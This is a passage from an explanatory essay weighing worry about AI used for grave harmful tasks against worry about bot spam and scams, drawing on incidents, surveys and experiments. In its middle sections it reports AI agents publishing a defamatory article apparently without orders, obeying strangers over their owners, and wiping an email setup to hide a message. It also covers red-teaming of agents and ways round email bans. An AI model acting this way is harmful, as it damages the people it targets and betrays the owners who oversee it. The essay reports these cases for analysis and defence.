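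Supervision also mattered. AI Village's operators were reading their agents' output, the agents' emails linked to the project, and a complaint on Christmas Day led to a new rule the next day. MJ Rathbun's target had nobody to complain to. An operator could have prevented the incident by spending a minute or two reading the article before publication.

Three cases can't establish how much each factor contributes, because they became famous for being strange and they differ in model, tools, goal and supervision all at once. A proper test would give the same goal to several models under strict and loose supervision. The cases also don't show that the goal is unimportant. A kind goal led to annoying emails, whereas the criminal who used Claude Code for extortion attacked at least 17 organisations. But the cases do show that a policy of looking only for evil instructions is inadequate, because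 it would have flagged neither AI Village's instruction nor MJ Rathbun's.

### One person with a thousand bots

Shambaugh's larger fear is that someone will deliberately direct bots to do what MJ Rathbun may have done without orders. *Revenge of the Angry Bot*, a New York Times column by Spiers, describes the threat as one bad actor directing a thousand bots to compile dossiers on people, mixing real and fake information. An employer's chatbot might later repeat the fake parts, or a blackmailer might use them. Shambaugh had the skill and free time to publish a rebuttal the same day, but expects that "the next thousand people won't be ready".

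This scenario falls under both worries. It has the volume, automation and fake content of bot spam, but each message attacks a particular person, and the operator intends serious harm.

Shambaugh adds that it makes little difference whether the attacks come from a few bad actors with swarms of agents or from a fraction of badly supervised agents. If only one in 2,600 of the agents registered on Moltbook behaved as MJ Rathbun did, they would attack a thousand people without any malicious operator, and the victims would be no better off than if the attacks had been deliberate. But the difference matters when choosing a defence. A careless operator might respond to a warning, a safer default setting or the threat of a lawsuit, while a malicious one would look for a way around all three.

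### Defences that serve both

Identifying the people who operate agents seems most likely to help with both problems. AI Village's emails named the project, so recipients could find someone responsible. Shambaugh found that this was practically impossible with OpenClaw. Setting up an agent requires no registration, and Moltbook asked only for an unverified X account. Shapira and colleagues note that NIST, the American standards agency, made agent identity a priority in February 2026.

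A determined criminal can still use somebody else's identity, as the French-speaking activist did with stolen access keys. Identification also carries a risk, because a register of everyone who runs an agent would be useful to the kind of government Amodei fears most, one that uses AI to hold on to power.

Liability depends on identification, since a victim can't sue an unknown person. It would probably help most with carelessness, because an operator who expected to pay for defamation would have a reason to read an agent's articles before they were published. Making AI developers pay instead is difficult when, as with MJ Rathbun, the operator switches between models from several companies and none of them sees everything the agent does. Liability also deters people only up to what they own. Nobody could pay for a million deaths, and the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't deter a terrorist who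 is willing to die.

Sending limits are much more one-sided, hindering spam far more than targeted attacks. Suppose an email provider allows 100 messages a day per account, and each new account costs a dollar. A spammer who wants to send a million messages a day needs 10,000 accounts, which cost $10,000. Someone trying to steal passwords from 300 hospital employees needs three accounts, which cost $3. The limit wouldn't have helped in this section's incidents. AI Village's 157 acts over four days come to about 40 a day, even if a single account sent them all, and MJ Rathbun needed only one article.

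Such limits depend on account checks, because a limit per account is useless if anyone can open more accounts for free. Willison noticed that taking away the AI Village agents' email accounts might not have stopped them, since an agent with a browser can sign up for free webmail somewhere else. A check by the webmail company would catch some agents that ignored their instructions. At AI companies, similar checks make it harder for a banned customer to return under another name.

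They do nothing about a model that runs on the operator's own computer. Clark warned that once models with public weights could support agents like those on Moltbook, companies would no longer be able to control the agents through their platforms. Such models had more or less arrived when Clark wrote. Four of the six agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on Kimi K2.5, a model with public weights.

Making agents harder to manipulate gets less attention than these measures but may serve both purposes better than sending limits. Shapira and colleagues had twenty researchers try to break their agents over two weeks, and the agents repeatedly obeyed people who didn't own them. In one case a researcher asked someone else's agent to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so, with the researcher's approval, it reset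 its whole email setup and lost access to its mail. Such obedience could let a spammer send junk from the owner's account or a spy get into the owner's company.

### Attacks that need to succeed only once

The main difficulty with treating the two as one problem is that the last steps of a serious attack have little to do with spam. Screening DNA orders does not stop junk mail, and a classifier that blocks questions about viruses does not stop fake invoices. A power company has to repair its control systems however good its email filter is, so these safeguards need their own experts and budgets.

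Success against spam may also be very weak evidence that we can prevent disaster, because the two require different standards. A filter that stops 99% of a million junk messages lets through 10,000, which is tolerable. But if 100 people attempt a mass killing and a safeguard stops each with the same 99% reliability, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. Spam filters also became good partly by learning from billions of examples, and nobody can improve a defence against engineered plagues that way.

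Defenders of the single-problem view can reply that they proposed shared defences in addition to the special safeguards, not as a replacement. Shared defences act earlier, while an attacker is still opening accounts, hiring agents and writing to employees. If these defences stopped half of the 100 attackers, and the special safeguard caught 99% of the rest, the chance of a disaster would fall from 63% to about 39%. The same measures would be worth having even if they only stopped scams.

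The calculation is generous, though, because it assumes the two layers fail independently. Someone clever enough to get past the second is probably better than average at getting past the first, so the half stopped by the shared defences would mostly be people who were going to fail anyway. The reply is more convincing for hacking, which can start with a deceptive email or a hijacked agent, than for a biologist who works alone and never needs to message a stranger.

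## Whether the amount of worry matches the amount of harm

People fear plane crashes more than heart disease, although heart disease kills far more people, one at a time. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* uses this comparison to show that sudden, violent disasters alarm people more than steady losses. A sinister task that shuts down a power grid would be sudden, like a plane crash, while bot scams do their harm steadily, like heart disease. If people judge AI in the same way, they may worry too much about sinister tasks and too little about bots.

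Research on risk perception predicts several distortions of this kind, but surveys about AI show only some of them.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, found that people see a hazard as riskier if it inspires dread or is unfamiliar, and don't judge it only by how many people it kills. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on rare disasters, associates dread with fear, the potential for catastrophe, and an unfair division of risks and benefits. It describes unfamiliar hazards as new and hard to observe, with delayed harm.

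An engineered plague scores high on both qualities, and junk email scores low. Scams fall in between, since most are familiar but those that use a cloned voice are new and rather frightening. The theory predicts the most worry about sinister tasks, less about scams and the least about slop.

The second half of that prediction holds. In Clearer Thinking's survey, scams ranked far above low-quality content. But superintelligence, probably the most dreadful and least familiar item on the list, effectively tied with low-quality content, and weaponised drones ranked below scams. In the ABC poll, more than twice as many people saw a high risk of AI hacking as of human extinction. Perhaps people discount a dreadful outcome if they find it hard to believe in, whereas many of the hazards Slovic studied, such as nuclear power, plainly existed.

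Some worry may have little to do with the particular danger. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI and road safety, notes that people who feel threatened by one kind of technology tend to feel threatened by others. This fits the positive correlations between concerns in the Clearer Thinking survey. A person's high score for bots may partly reflect general unease about AI.

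### Memorable news and daily annoyance

People tend to think an event is more common if they can easily recall an example, an effect psychologists call *availability*. News coverage makes unusual events easy to recall. In The Wilson Quarterly's *Fearful Confusion*, the social psychologist Ruscio compares shark attacks, which get films and headlines, with falling aeroplane parts, which by Ruscio's figures kill 30 times as many people in an average year.

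For AI, availability could increase either worry, so it doesn't predict which should be greater. Escaped AI agents get headlines that ordinary scams don't, but people who encounter scam attempts every day are reminded of them without news coverage. Availability does predict that worry should rise after a month of alarming news, but the Reuters/Ipsos polls found little or no rise in September 2026.

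Availability, or how easily examples come to mind, fits the answers to Pew's open question better. More people mentioned damage to accurate information, which they can see online, than crime or other nefarious uses.

*Habituation*, the fading of a reaction to something that keeps happening, should reduce worry about bots. Someone who deletes five scam texts a day may stop finding them alarming, even if the danger is unchanged. Habituation could explain why low-quality content ranks low among people's worries, but a simpler explanation is that such content does little harm. Habituation doesn't explain worry about scams well, because they are just as routine but rank near the top, and most people in the U.S. News survey had changed their habits because of them.

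Lower worry can also reflect lower risk, since a person who has learned to delete suspicious texts is less likely to be harmed by the next one. To distinguish this learning from habituation, researchers would have to question the same people for years and record how many scams reached them, which none of these surveys did.

### Risk to society and risk to oneself

People often expect a danger to affect others more than themselves. Fischhoff and colleagues describe a national survey that tested for this in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks. Americans estimated how likely each of eight events was to happen to them in the next year, and to the "average American". Because the respondents were a random sample, the average of their own risks should match the risk to the average American. If their average estimates of the two differ, at least one must be wrong.

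Surveys about AI, such as YouGov's, also find that more people expect harm to society than to their own lives. Both expectations could be right, because harm to society includes harm that individuals don't notice. If fake accounts swung an election, the whole country would suffer, but most citizens might not be able to name a personal loss.

A pollster could ask people to estimate their own chance of losing money to a scam in the next year, then compare the average answer with the share who did. Unlike a question about "concern", this would show whether people overestimate or underestimate the danger. Gallup found that about 6% of adults lost money to a scam in 2025. If the rate stayed near that, an average estimate of 30% would be too high and 1% too low.

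### Comparing expected losses

Risk analysts often compare dangers by *expected loss*, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. Let *S* be the yearly loss from scams, *D* the loss from one disaster, and *p* the probability of that disaster in any one year. The disaster's expected annual loss is *pD*, which equals the yearly loss from scams when *p* = *S*/*D*.

Gallup estimated that Americans lose $68 billion a year to scams. A disaster costing $10 trillion, a figure chosen only for illustration, would have the same expected annual loss if its probability were 0.68% a year, or about once in 147 years. If it were more likely than that, its expected loss would be greater. The table shows how this break-even probability changes under different assumptions.

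| Scam losses counted | Cost of the disaster | Break-even probability per year | About once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, $68 billion | $10 trillion | 0.68% | 147 years |
| Half, if only half are automated, $34 billion | $10 trillion | 0.34% | 294 years |
| The 12% in which victims noticed AI, $8.2 billion | $10 trillion | 0.08% | 1,200 years |
| All, $68 billion | $100 trillion | 0.068% | 1,470 years |
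| Half, $34 billion | $100 trillion | 0.034% | 2,900 years |

(The third row assumes that scams with AI cost as much on average as scams without it.)

Each change in the table makes it easier for the disaster to outweigh the scams, but other reasonable changes make it harder. A disaster costing $1 trillion would need a 6.8% chance of happening each year to match the scams. If the disaster would strike the whole world, the comparison should also include scams outside the United States. Gallup's margin of error alone could put the first row anywhere from 0.33% to 1.14%.

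Small yearly probabilities can also mislead. A risk of 0.68% a year comes to about 6.6% over ten years, which most people would not call remote.

The sum leaves out much, including deaths. Economists sometimes put a price on deaths, and at $10 million each, a million deaths come to $10 trillion. A plague that killed a million people would therefore reach the table's lower figure even without any damage to the economy. Many people reject such prices, and they can't use the table to assess a danger whose main harm is death.

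It also ignores whether anyone can repair the damage. A bank can refund a scam victim, but nobody can undo a mass killing.

A $4,000 loss is also the same in the total whether the family is poor or rich, although it means more to a poor one. On the other hand, the scammer still has the stolen money, whereas a wrecked power station is of no use to anyone. An economist measuring the loss to society as a whole would therefore start with a figure below $68 billion, then add the distress, the precautions and the honest sales that never happened.

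*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) objects to multiplying probability by loss, because this assumes that society should be indifferent between a rare, large loss and frequent, small ones with the same expected value. Most people don't judge risk so narrowly, and they have good reason not to. Hospitals and banks can absorb a steady flow of fraud victims, but the same total loss in a single week could overwhelm them.

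The biggest unknown is the probability, *p*. There are no past AI disasters to count, so *p* has to come from people's judgement, and specialists are the obvious people to ask.

### What AI researchers worry about

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024 and kept 4,260 responses. Of these respondents, 3,718 described in their own words the one thing that worried them most. The team sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories, with up to three categories per answer.

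Malicious use was the most common concern, named by 10.6% of respondents, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm to humanity, while 1.1% named slop and 0.9% named fraud. One researcher was not worried at all about rogue superintelligence, but was worried about people using much stupider AI for their own benefit. Most Americans in Quinnipiac's poll also picked humans over autonomous agents as the greater concern.

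O'Donovan and colleagues consider the 3% for existential risk a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative, long-term risks. It shows that existential risk wasn't most researchers' main worry, but the question didn't measure how many worried about it to a lesser degree. Someone who saw a 5% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of mass unemployment could easily have answered "jobs". Likewise, the 0.9% for fraud doesn't mean researchers think scams are harmless.

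Another question in the same survey let researchers choose several possible harms from a list. Their top three were cybercrime, disinformation and the use of data without consent, the same three that the British public chose in a 2023 government survey. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was reduced social interaction. The groups differed much more on whether the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, with 9% of the surveyed researchers saying they do, compared with 28% of the British public.

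The researchers' answers therefore don't support the idea that the public fears the wrong things out of ignorance. But the comparison is loose, since the researchers came from 92 countries and the public sample from one. Only about 4% of the people invited gave usable responses, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. The survey also took place more than a year before Anthropic disclosed the extortion and espionage campaigns, so malicious use might get a larger share today.

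### What risk specialists worry about

Many AI researchers work on better models and have no special knowledge of how criminals use them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a *Delphi study* of 24 risks with 272 experts on AI's harms, recruited from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This one had three rounds between September and November 2025.

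Each expert could choose up to three top concerns for the next five years. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Of the 272 experts, only about 13 more chose weapons and cyberattacks than chose disinformation and influence, which is too small a difference to establish a firm order.

The study's categories don't match the two worries. "Disinformation and influence" includes networks of fake accounts, but also government surveillance and automated censorship, which are closer to sinister tasks than to bot spam. There was a separate category for fraud and scams but none for bot spam. The study shows that specialists worry about deception nearly as much as about weapons, but it doesn't show how they would rank power cuts and junk mail.

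The experts also estimated how bad each risk could be, this time only for risks they knew well. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, which meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If governments and companies took no further precautions, the experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm within five years was 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.8% for false information. With practical, affordable precautions, the estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12%.

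The experts' 21% estimate can support either side, depending on how much the catastrophe would cost. Spread evenly over five years, it is about 4.6% a year, far above the 0.68% break-even point. But that break-even point was for a disaster costing $10 trillion, and the experts' threshold was $100 billion. The expected annual loss would be $4.6 billion for a $100 billion catastrophe, a fifteenth of Gallup's estimate for scams, and $460 billion for a $10 trillion one, almost seven times that estimate.

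The scale has a gap between "severe" losses, which ended at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which began at $100 billion. The team raised the upper threshold after finding in a pilot test that some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. Gallup's figure for American scam losses, $68 billion a year, falls in this gap. Scam losses can still reach the catastrophic range as they accumulate. At that rate they would total $340 billion over five years, although AI would be responsible for only part of it.

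Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts aren't trained forecasters and that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually concerned. The experts also rated the risks they worked on, which they may consider especially serious. Earlier research found that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do. Forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but those were for much larger disasters, including one with 800 million deaths.

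Even these specialists' concern didn't always match their estimates of harm. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among their top concerns but only twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest this may be because everyone could choose it as a concern, including people with no expertise in it, or because the severity scale missed something the experts cared about. Both explanations could also apply to the public.

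### Risks that people miss

Worry can also be too low because people don't know that a risk exists. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, April 2026) tested this with 960 Americans and an invented chatbot called Waso. The researchers based 24 scenarios on reported incidents, covering 12 kinds of failure, including made-up facts and malicious use. In one scenario, the participant is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks Waso for recipes. Eight experts checked which kind of failure each scenario illustrated.

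Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as false statements, but often unaware of failures that start with a developer's choices about design and release, such as how to collect and use data. Li and colleagues also cite a study of image generators whose participants knew about risks to society, such as job losses, but overlooked legal risks to themselves, such as copyright claims.

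If this pattern extends to the two worries, people probably judge the harm from bot spam more accurately than the harm from AI being given harmful tasks. They can see when an article is bad, but few know whether a developer has tested its model for help with weapons, or what happens to the safeguards once it publishes the weights. However, Li and colleagues didn't ask about those decisions, and their scenarios put participants in the position of a chatbot's user, whereas most victims of a scam or a cyberattack never use the attacker's AI. Bots can also be hard to spot, since the most convincing ones pass for people.

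### Is either worry excessive?

Polls can't show whether a worry is excessive, because they don't measure how much worry the harm deserves. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about human survival. That share is arguably too low if the chance of extinction is 5%, and much too high if it is one in a billion.

Neither worry about scams nor worry about low-quality content looks excessive, though worry about scams is easier to judge. Scam losses are large even at the low end of Gallup's range, so people have good reason to rank scams near the top. Worry about low-quality content is fairly low, and so is the measured harm.

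Criminals have already used AI for hacking, which partly justifies worry about AI being given harmful tasks. For plagues and permanent dictatorships, there is no probability estimate that most specialists accept, and changing a few assumptions can move the break-even point in the expected-loss calculation twentyfold. People can therefore reasonably be very worried about these outcomes or only slightly worried. None of these studies can support the belief of the 17% of Americans who told Public First that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or the belief that the chance of a disaster is zero.

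## Whether worry about one displaces worry about the other

The best evidence suggests that worry about AI catastrophe doesn't displace people's worry about damage AI is already doing, at least not quickly. There is much less evidence about whether it displaces attention at newspapers, charities and governments, which have obvious limits on their time and money. Many critics think that talk of catastrophe does draw attention away from existing damage, and that this suits the companies responsible. If people simply added worry about catastrophe to their other worries, even too much of it would do little harm.

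### The distraction claim

The claim that worry about one AI risk distracts from others is older than ChatGPT. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from 2022, reports experts' concern that stories about superintelligence may distract people from pressing issues. The claim became a public argument in May 2023, when AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a reply the next day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, critics asked whether this threat was as pressing as the pandemic or the war in Ukraine.

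That June an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, pick out two of its complaints. One is that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. The other is that such talk lets a few executives and technologists dominate the debate. Gebru, who had opposed the call for a pause, described the warnings as a diversion by people who were also investing heavily in AI.

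The claim came back strongly in 2026, as AI companies issued their own warnings. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender summarises the companies' message as "look over here", never mind the environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. In their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI's existential threat. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

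Some critics think AI companies' warnings are advertising, because a frightening product sounds powerful. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's own account of an alarming episode with GPT-4 left out the prompts and help that people had given the model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), accepts that many people at these companies believe what they say, but thinks a decade of such talk has still made the companies richer and more powerful.

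It is hard to tell whether AI companies benefit from fear of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues note that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear. They add that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually played down the dangers of their products. (One of the team works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction risk.) Lennard mentions that AI shares fell during the September warnings, which would be odd if the warnings worked as advertising. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, was one prominent person who made the distraction claim in 2023, and a company facing new rules on powerful models may find it convenient to talk about present harms instead.

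These critics are seldom thinking of bot spam. They often list misinformation, but also biased algorithms, data centres and working conditions. Lennard includes the use of AI in war, which can itself be a harmful task. When they object to talk of catastrophe, they mostly mean loss of control. Their argument is therefore about a different pair of worries, and evidence for or against it applies to harmful tasks and bot spam only by analogy.

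### The complaint in reverse

Everyday experience with AI could also make serious dangers harder to believe in. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts an Anthropic employee, who watches the newest models all day and is sometimes spooked, with ordinary Americans, who find AI sometimes delightful and sometimes unimpressive. When companies tell these Americans that AI will transform their lives, many "wonder what the fuss is about".

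Axios was describing people's own use of AI, but spam and slop could have the same effect. Someone who knows AI mainly as the source of bad articles and clumsy fake invoices may doubt that it could help anyone shut down a power grid. This is plausible, but little evidence supports it. If slop made people dismiss catastrophe, those most bothered by slop should worry less about superintelligence. In Clearer Thinking's survey, however, people who worried more about any one of the concerns tended to worry more about all the others. The effect could still exist, because a generally anxious person could score high on both concerns and still take superintelligence a little less seriously than they would without the slop.

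### Why attention might run out

The psychologist Elke Weber is the best-known advocate of the idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", a phrase that the Association for Psychological Science credits to Patricia Linville and a colleague. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), Weber warned campaigners that raising concern about global warming might reduce concern about other risks. In Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, Weber uses the same idea to explain why American concern about the climate dipped after the September 11 attacks in 2001 and again during the 2008 financial crisis.

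The two dips coincided with two disasters, which is suggestive, but surveying the same people before and after a disaster is a better test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after the pandemic had begun. There was little sign that they had become less worried about climate change, and they rated it a bigger threat than COVID-19.

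However, the review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* reports some evidence that worry about the climate, online discussion of it and attention to news about it all fell during the pandemic. The two sets of results may be compatible, because a person can stop talking about a problem without becoming less worried about it. A rival theory, which *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls affect generalisation, is that someone frightened by one danger becomes more nervous about others.

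In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, the sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) treat public attention as a scarce resource for which problems compete in the media and other public arenas. Each arena has a "carrying capacity", such as the number of pages in a newspaper or the number of days a legislative committee has for hearings. To stay on the agenda, a problem also needs sustained drama, which is easier to supply for an escaped AI agent than for another fake parcel notice.

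On this theory, one problem can displace another in the news without changing how worried people are about either. Suppose a newspaper has room for ten stories about AI a week and normally gives four of them to scams. If warnings of extinction take up eight, scams get two at most. Readers may still be as worried about scams as before, so a survey of them would show no displacement.

Attention can also fade without competition. Downs (1972) argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* that the public's sense of a crisis follows a cycle more than it follows real conditions. Experts know about a problem before anyone else cares. Then the public discovers it with alarm and enthusiasm for solving it, learns how much a solution would require, gradually gets bored, and moves on. If interest in fake accounts has fallen since the years after the 2016 election, boredom could explain the decline as well as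 fear of superintelligence.

The timing of the cycle matters because governments respond to it. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested Downs's idea on American government and found that organisational activity on an issue peaked while public concern was highest or just afterwards. A problem that never becomes a leading public concern may therefore get less government attention as well as less news coverage.

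### The Zurich experiments

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim most directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited everyone through the survey platform Prolific and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. Nobody took part twice.

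Three groups of participants each read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how reading the existential headlines changed the ratings.

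| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
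| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The adjusted P value is stricter, to account for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if all the effects had been zero, three or four tests would probably have passed the usual threshold by chance.

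As intended, people who read the headlines thought AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of their seven ratings for immediate harm rose, although only the first rise was statistically significant. If worry about catastrophe distracted people from immediate harm, those ratings should have fallen.

The exception came in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, and the adjusted P value narrowly missed the significance threshold. This form of distraction also seems the most believable, because reading five headlines about extinction is unlikely to make people forget that misinformation exists but may make it seem less serious by comparison.

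The larger June study didn't find the drop seen in May. Its coefficient and unadjusted P value (0.45) imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect on impact from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A drop as large as May's is therefore unlikely for the people and questions in the June study. But the May study differed in that half its participants were British and each participant rated one statement of each kind, while those in June rated all of them. The May result was probably mostly chance, though a small contrast effect in some settings remains possible.

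Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about the same, which is strange if taken literally, because an existential harm could kill everyone. The impact question may have measured something vaguer than the amount of damage.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. This modest conclusion is about right, because the experiments make it hard to argue that a few alarming stories stop people thinking about misinformation and job losses. But they don't show what happens after months of such stories, which is closer to what Americans experienced in September 2026.

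The experiments also can't show whether institutions are distracted. Editors and foundations have to choose between concerns because they have limited space or money, while a person filling in rating scales can rate every concern highly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

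Hoes and Gilardi also did not compare sinister tasks with bot spam. Their existential headlines were about AI as a catastrophic threat, and their immediate harms included bias and job losses, which have little to do with bots. A closer test would show one group stories about criminals using AI to attack hospitals and another group stories about scams and fake accounts, then ask both groups about both dangers. Because people can rate both dangers as more worrying, the test could also have each person divide $100 of public money between the two, so that giving more to one would mean giving less to the other.

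### Searches, grants and headlines

Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on a comparison by Grunewald for evidence beyond individual opinion. In late 2023, after that spring's warnings about extinction, Grunewald looked at whether people and groups working on present harms had lost attention or money.

On the whole they hadn't. Their follower counts on Twitter grew at least as fast as before. A rise of one standard deviation in Google searches about existential risk went with a rise of about 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of about 0.3 in searches for copyright. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. These estimates assume that only general interest in AI drives both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is unrealistic. People also look up copyright for reasons unconnected with AI.

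The grants are easier to interpret. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Gebru's research institute also got a larger annual grant than before. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so some of this money may reflect their views before the warnings.

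The clearest sign of displacement was the international AI Safety Summit in Britain, where three of the four discussions of risk covered topics related to existential risk. Grunewald argues that this is because international meetings naturally focus on global dangers, as climate summits do. New American policy that year still covered fraud and bias.

The critics could still be right even if funding for present harms has grown. Suppose donors gave $100 million to all work on AI's dangers in one year, of which $60 million went to present harms. If the total rises to $300 million and the share for present harms falls to 40%, that work receives $120 million, which is twice as much money but a smaller share. Whether this counts as crowding out depends on whether the new money would otherwise have gone to present harms or to something unrelated, such as malaria. We can't tell which from Grunewald's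 figures, and none of them are about spam.

Displacement is probably easiest to imagine in news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 study of British headlines by Roe and Perkins as evidence that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes. Critics of the September 2026 coverage mostly offer examples. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accuses the American press of letting the industry talk it into weeks of panic. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that interviewers treated industry figures as authorities on the end of the world, while ignoring critics or confining them to a sceptics' corner.

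The coverage was certainly heavy, but that doesn't show what it replaced. Stories about extinction may have displaced stories about scams, or about something unrelated, such as football. To find out, someone would have to count articles on each subject for some months before and after the resignation at Anthropic, and check whether reports of scams fell by more than they usually vary.

### Whether worries about AI reinforce each other

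Some people who fear extinction deny the distraction claim and also argue that worries about AI usually strengthen one another, since learning a new reason to fear something rarely makes the old reasons less frightening.

There is some evidence that worry about one does not displace worry about the other. In the February experiment, reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm too. Narayanan, whose work supplies much of the case for attending to present harms, said in 2025 that he had decided more than a year earlier that he was wrong to argue that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. He had come to think the argument was wrong about political coalitions as well as individual opinion, because AI safety and AI ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's efforts despite being unwilling to work together.

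However, the June experiment found no significant rise in concern about immediate harms, so there is better evidence that the two worries don't displace each other than that they reinforce each other. Correlations between concerns in surveys can't settle this, since they don't show that one worry causes another.

The effect may also be limited to what people think of as AI. If a story about a rogue agent makes readers suspicious of AI in general, it could make them warier of cloned voices and AI slop, but there is no obvious reason it would make them warier of a fake shop. Victims in Gallup's survey noticed AI in only 12% of scams, so alarm about AI being given harmful tasks might not help people avoid most of the harm they worry about from bot spam.

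Warnings can also damage each other's credibility. People who fear extinction complain that when they list several dangers, opponents attack the least convincing one and ignore the rest. Some of them also think that American officials who disliked campaigns about bias came to distrust anything called "AI safety". Similarly, if predictions that AI will kill everyone by 2030 fail, people may listen less patiently to more ordinary warnings, such as a power company's warning about AI-assisted hacking. An experiment lasting a few minutes can't detect this kind of displacement.

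Limited resources are the simplest exception, and even people who make the reinforcement argument accept it. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which could reduce present harm but might do nothing about existential risk. Similarly, if a police unit with twenty online fraud investigators moves five of them to attacks on infrastructure, it has a quarter fewer people working on fraud, even if everyone is still just as worried about it.

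Whether it would be a mistake for one worry to displace the other depends on the size of the two dangers. Calling a worry a distraction assumes that it deserves less attention than it gets, and Price and Connelly object in *Nature and the machines* that the journal's editorial never considered the consequences of being wrong about this. For a similar reason, Grunewald came to think the dispute over distraction was unimportant. Time spent on extinction risk is wasted if the chance of extinction is negligible, even if nothing else suffers. But if the chance is more than 10% within a decade, as Hubinger believes, it would be sensible to take some investigators off fraud.

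## What governments and companies have done about each

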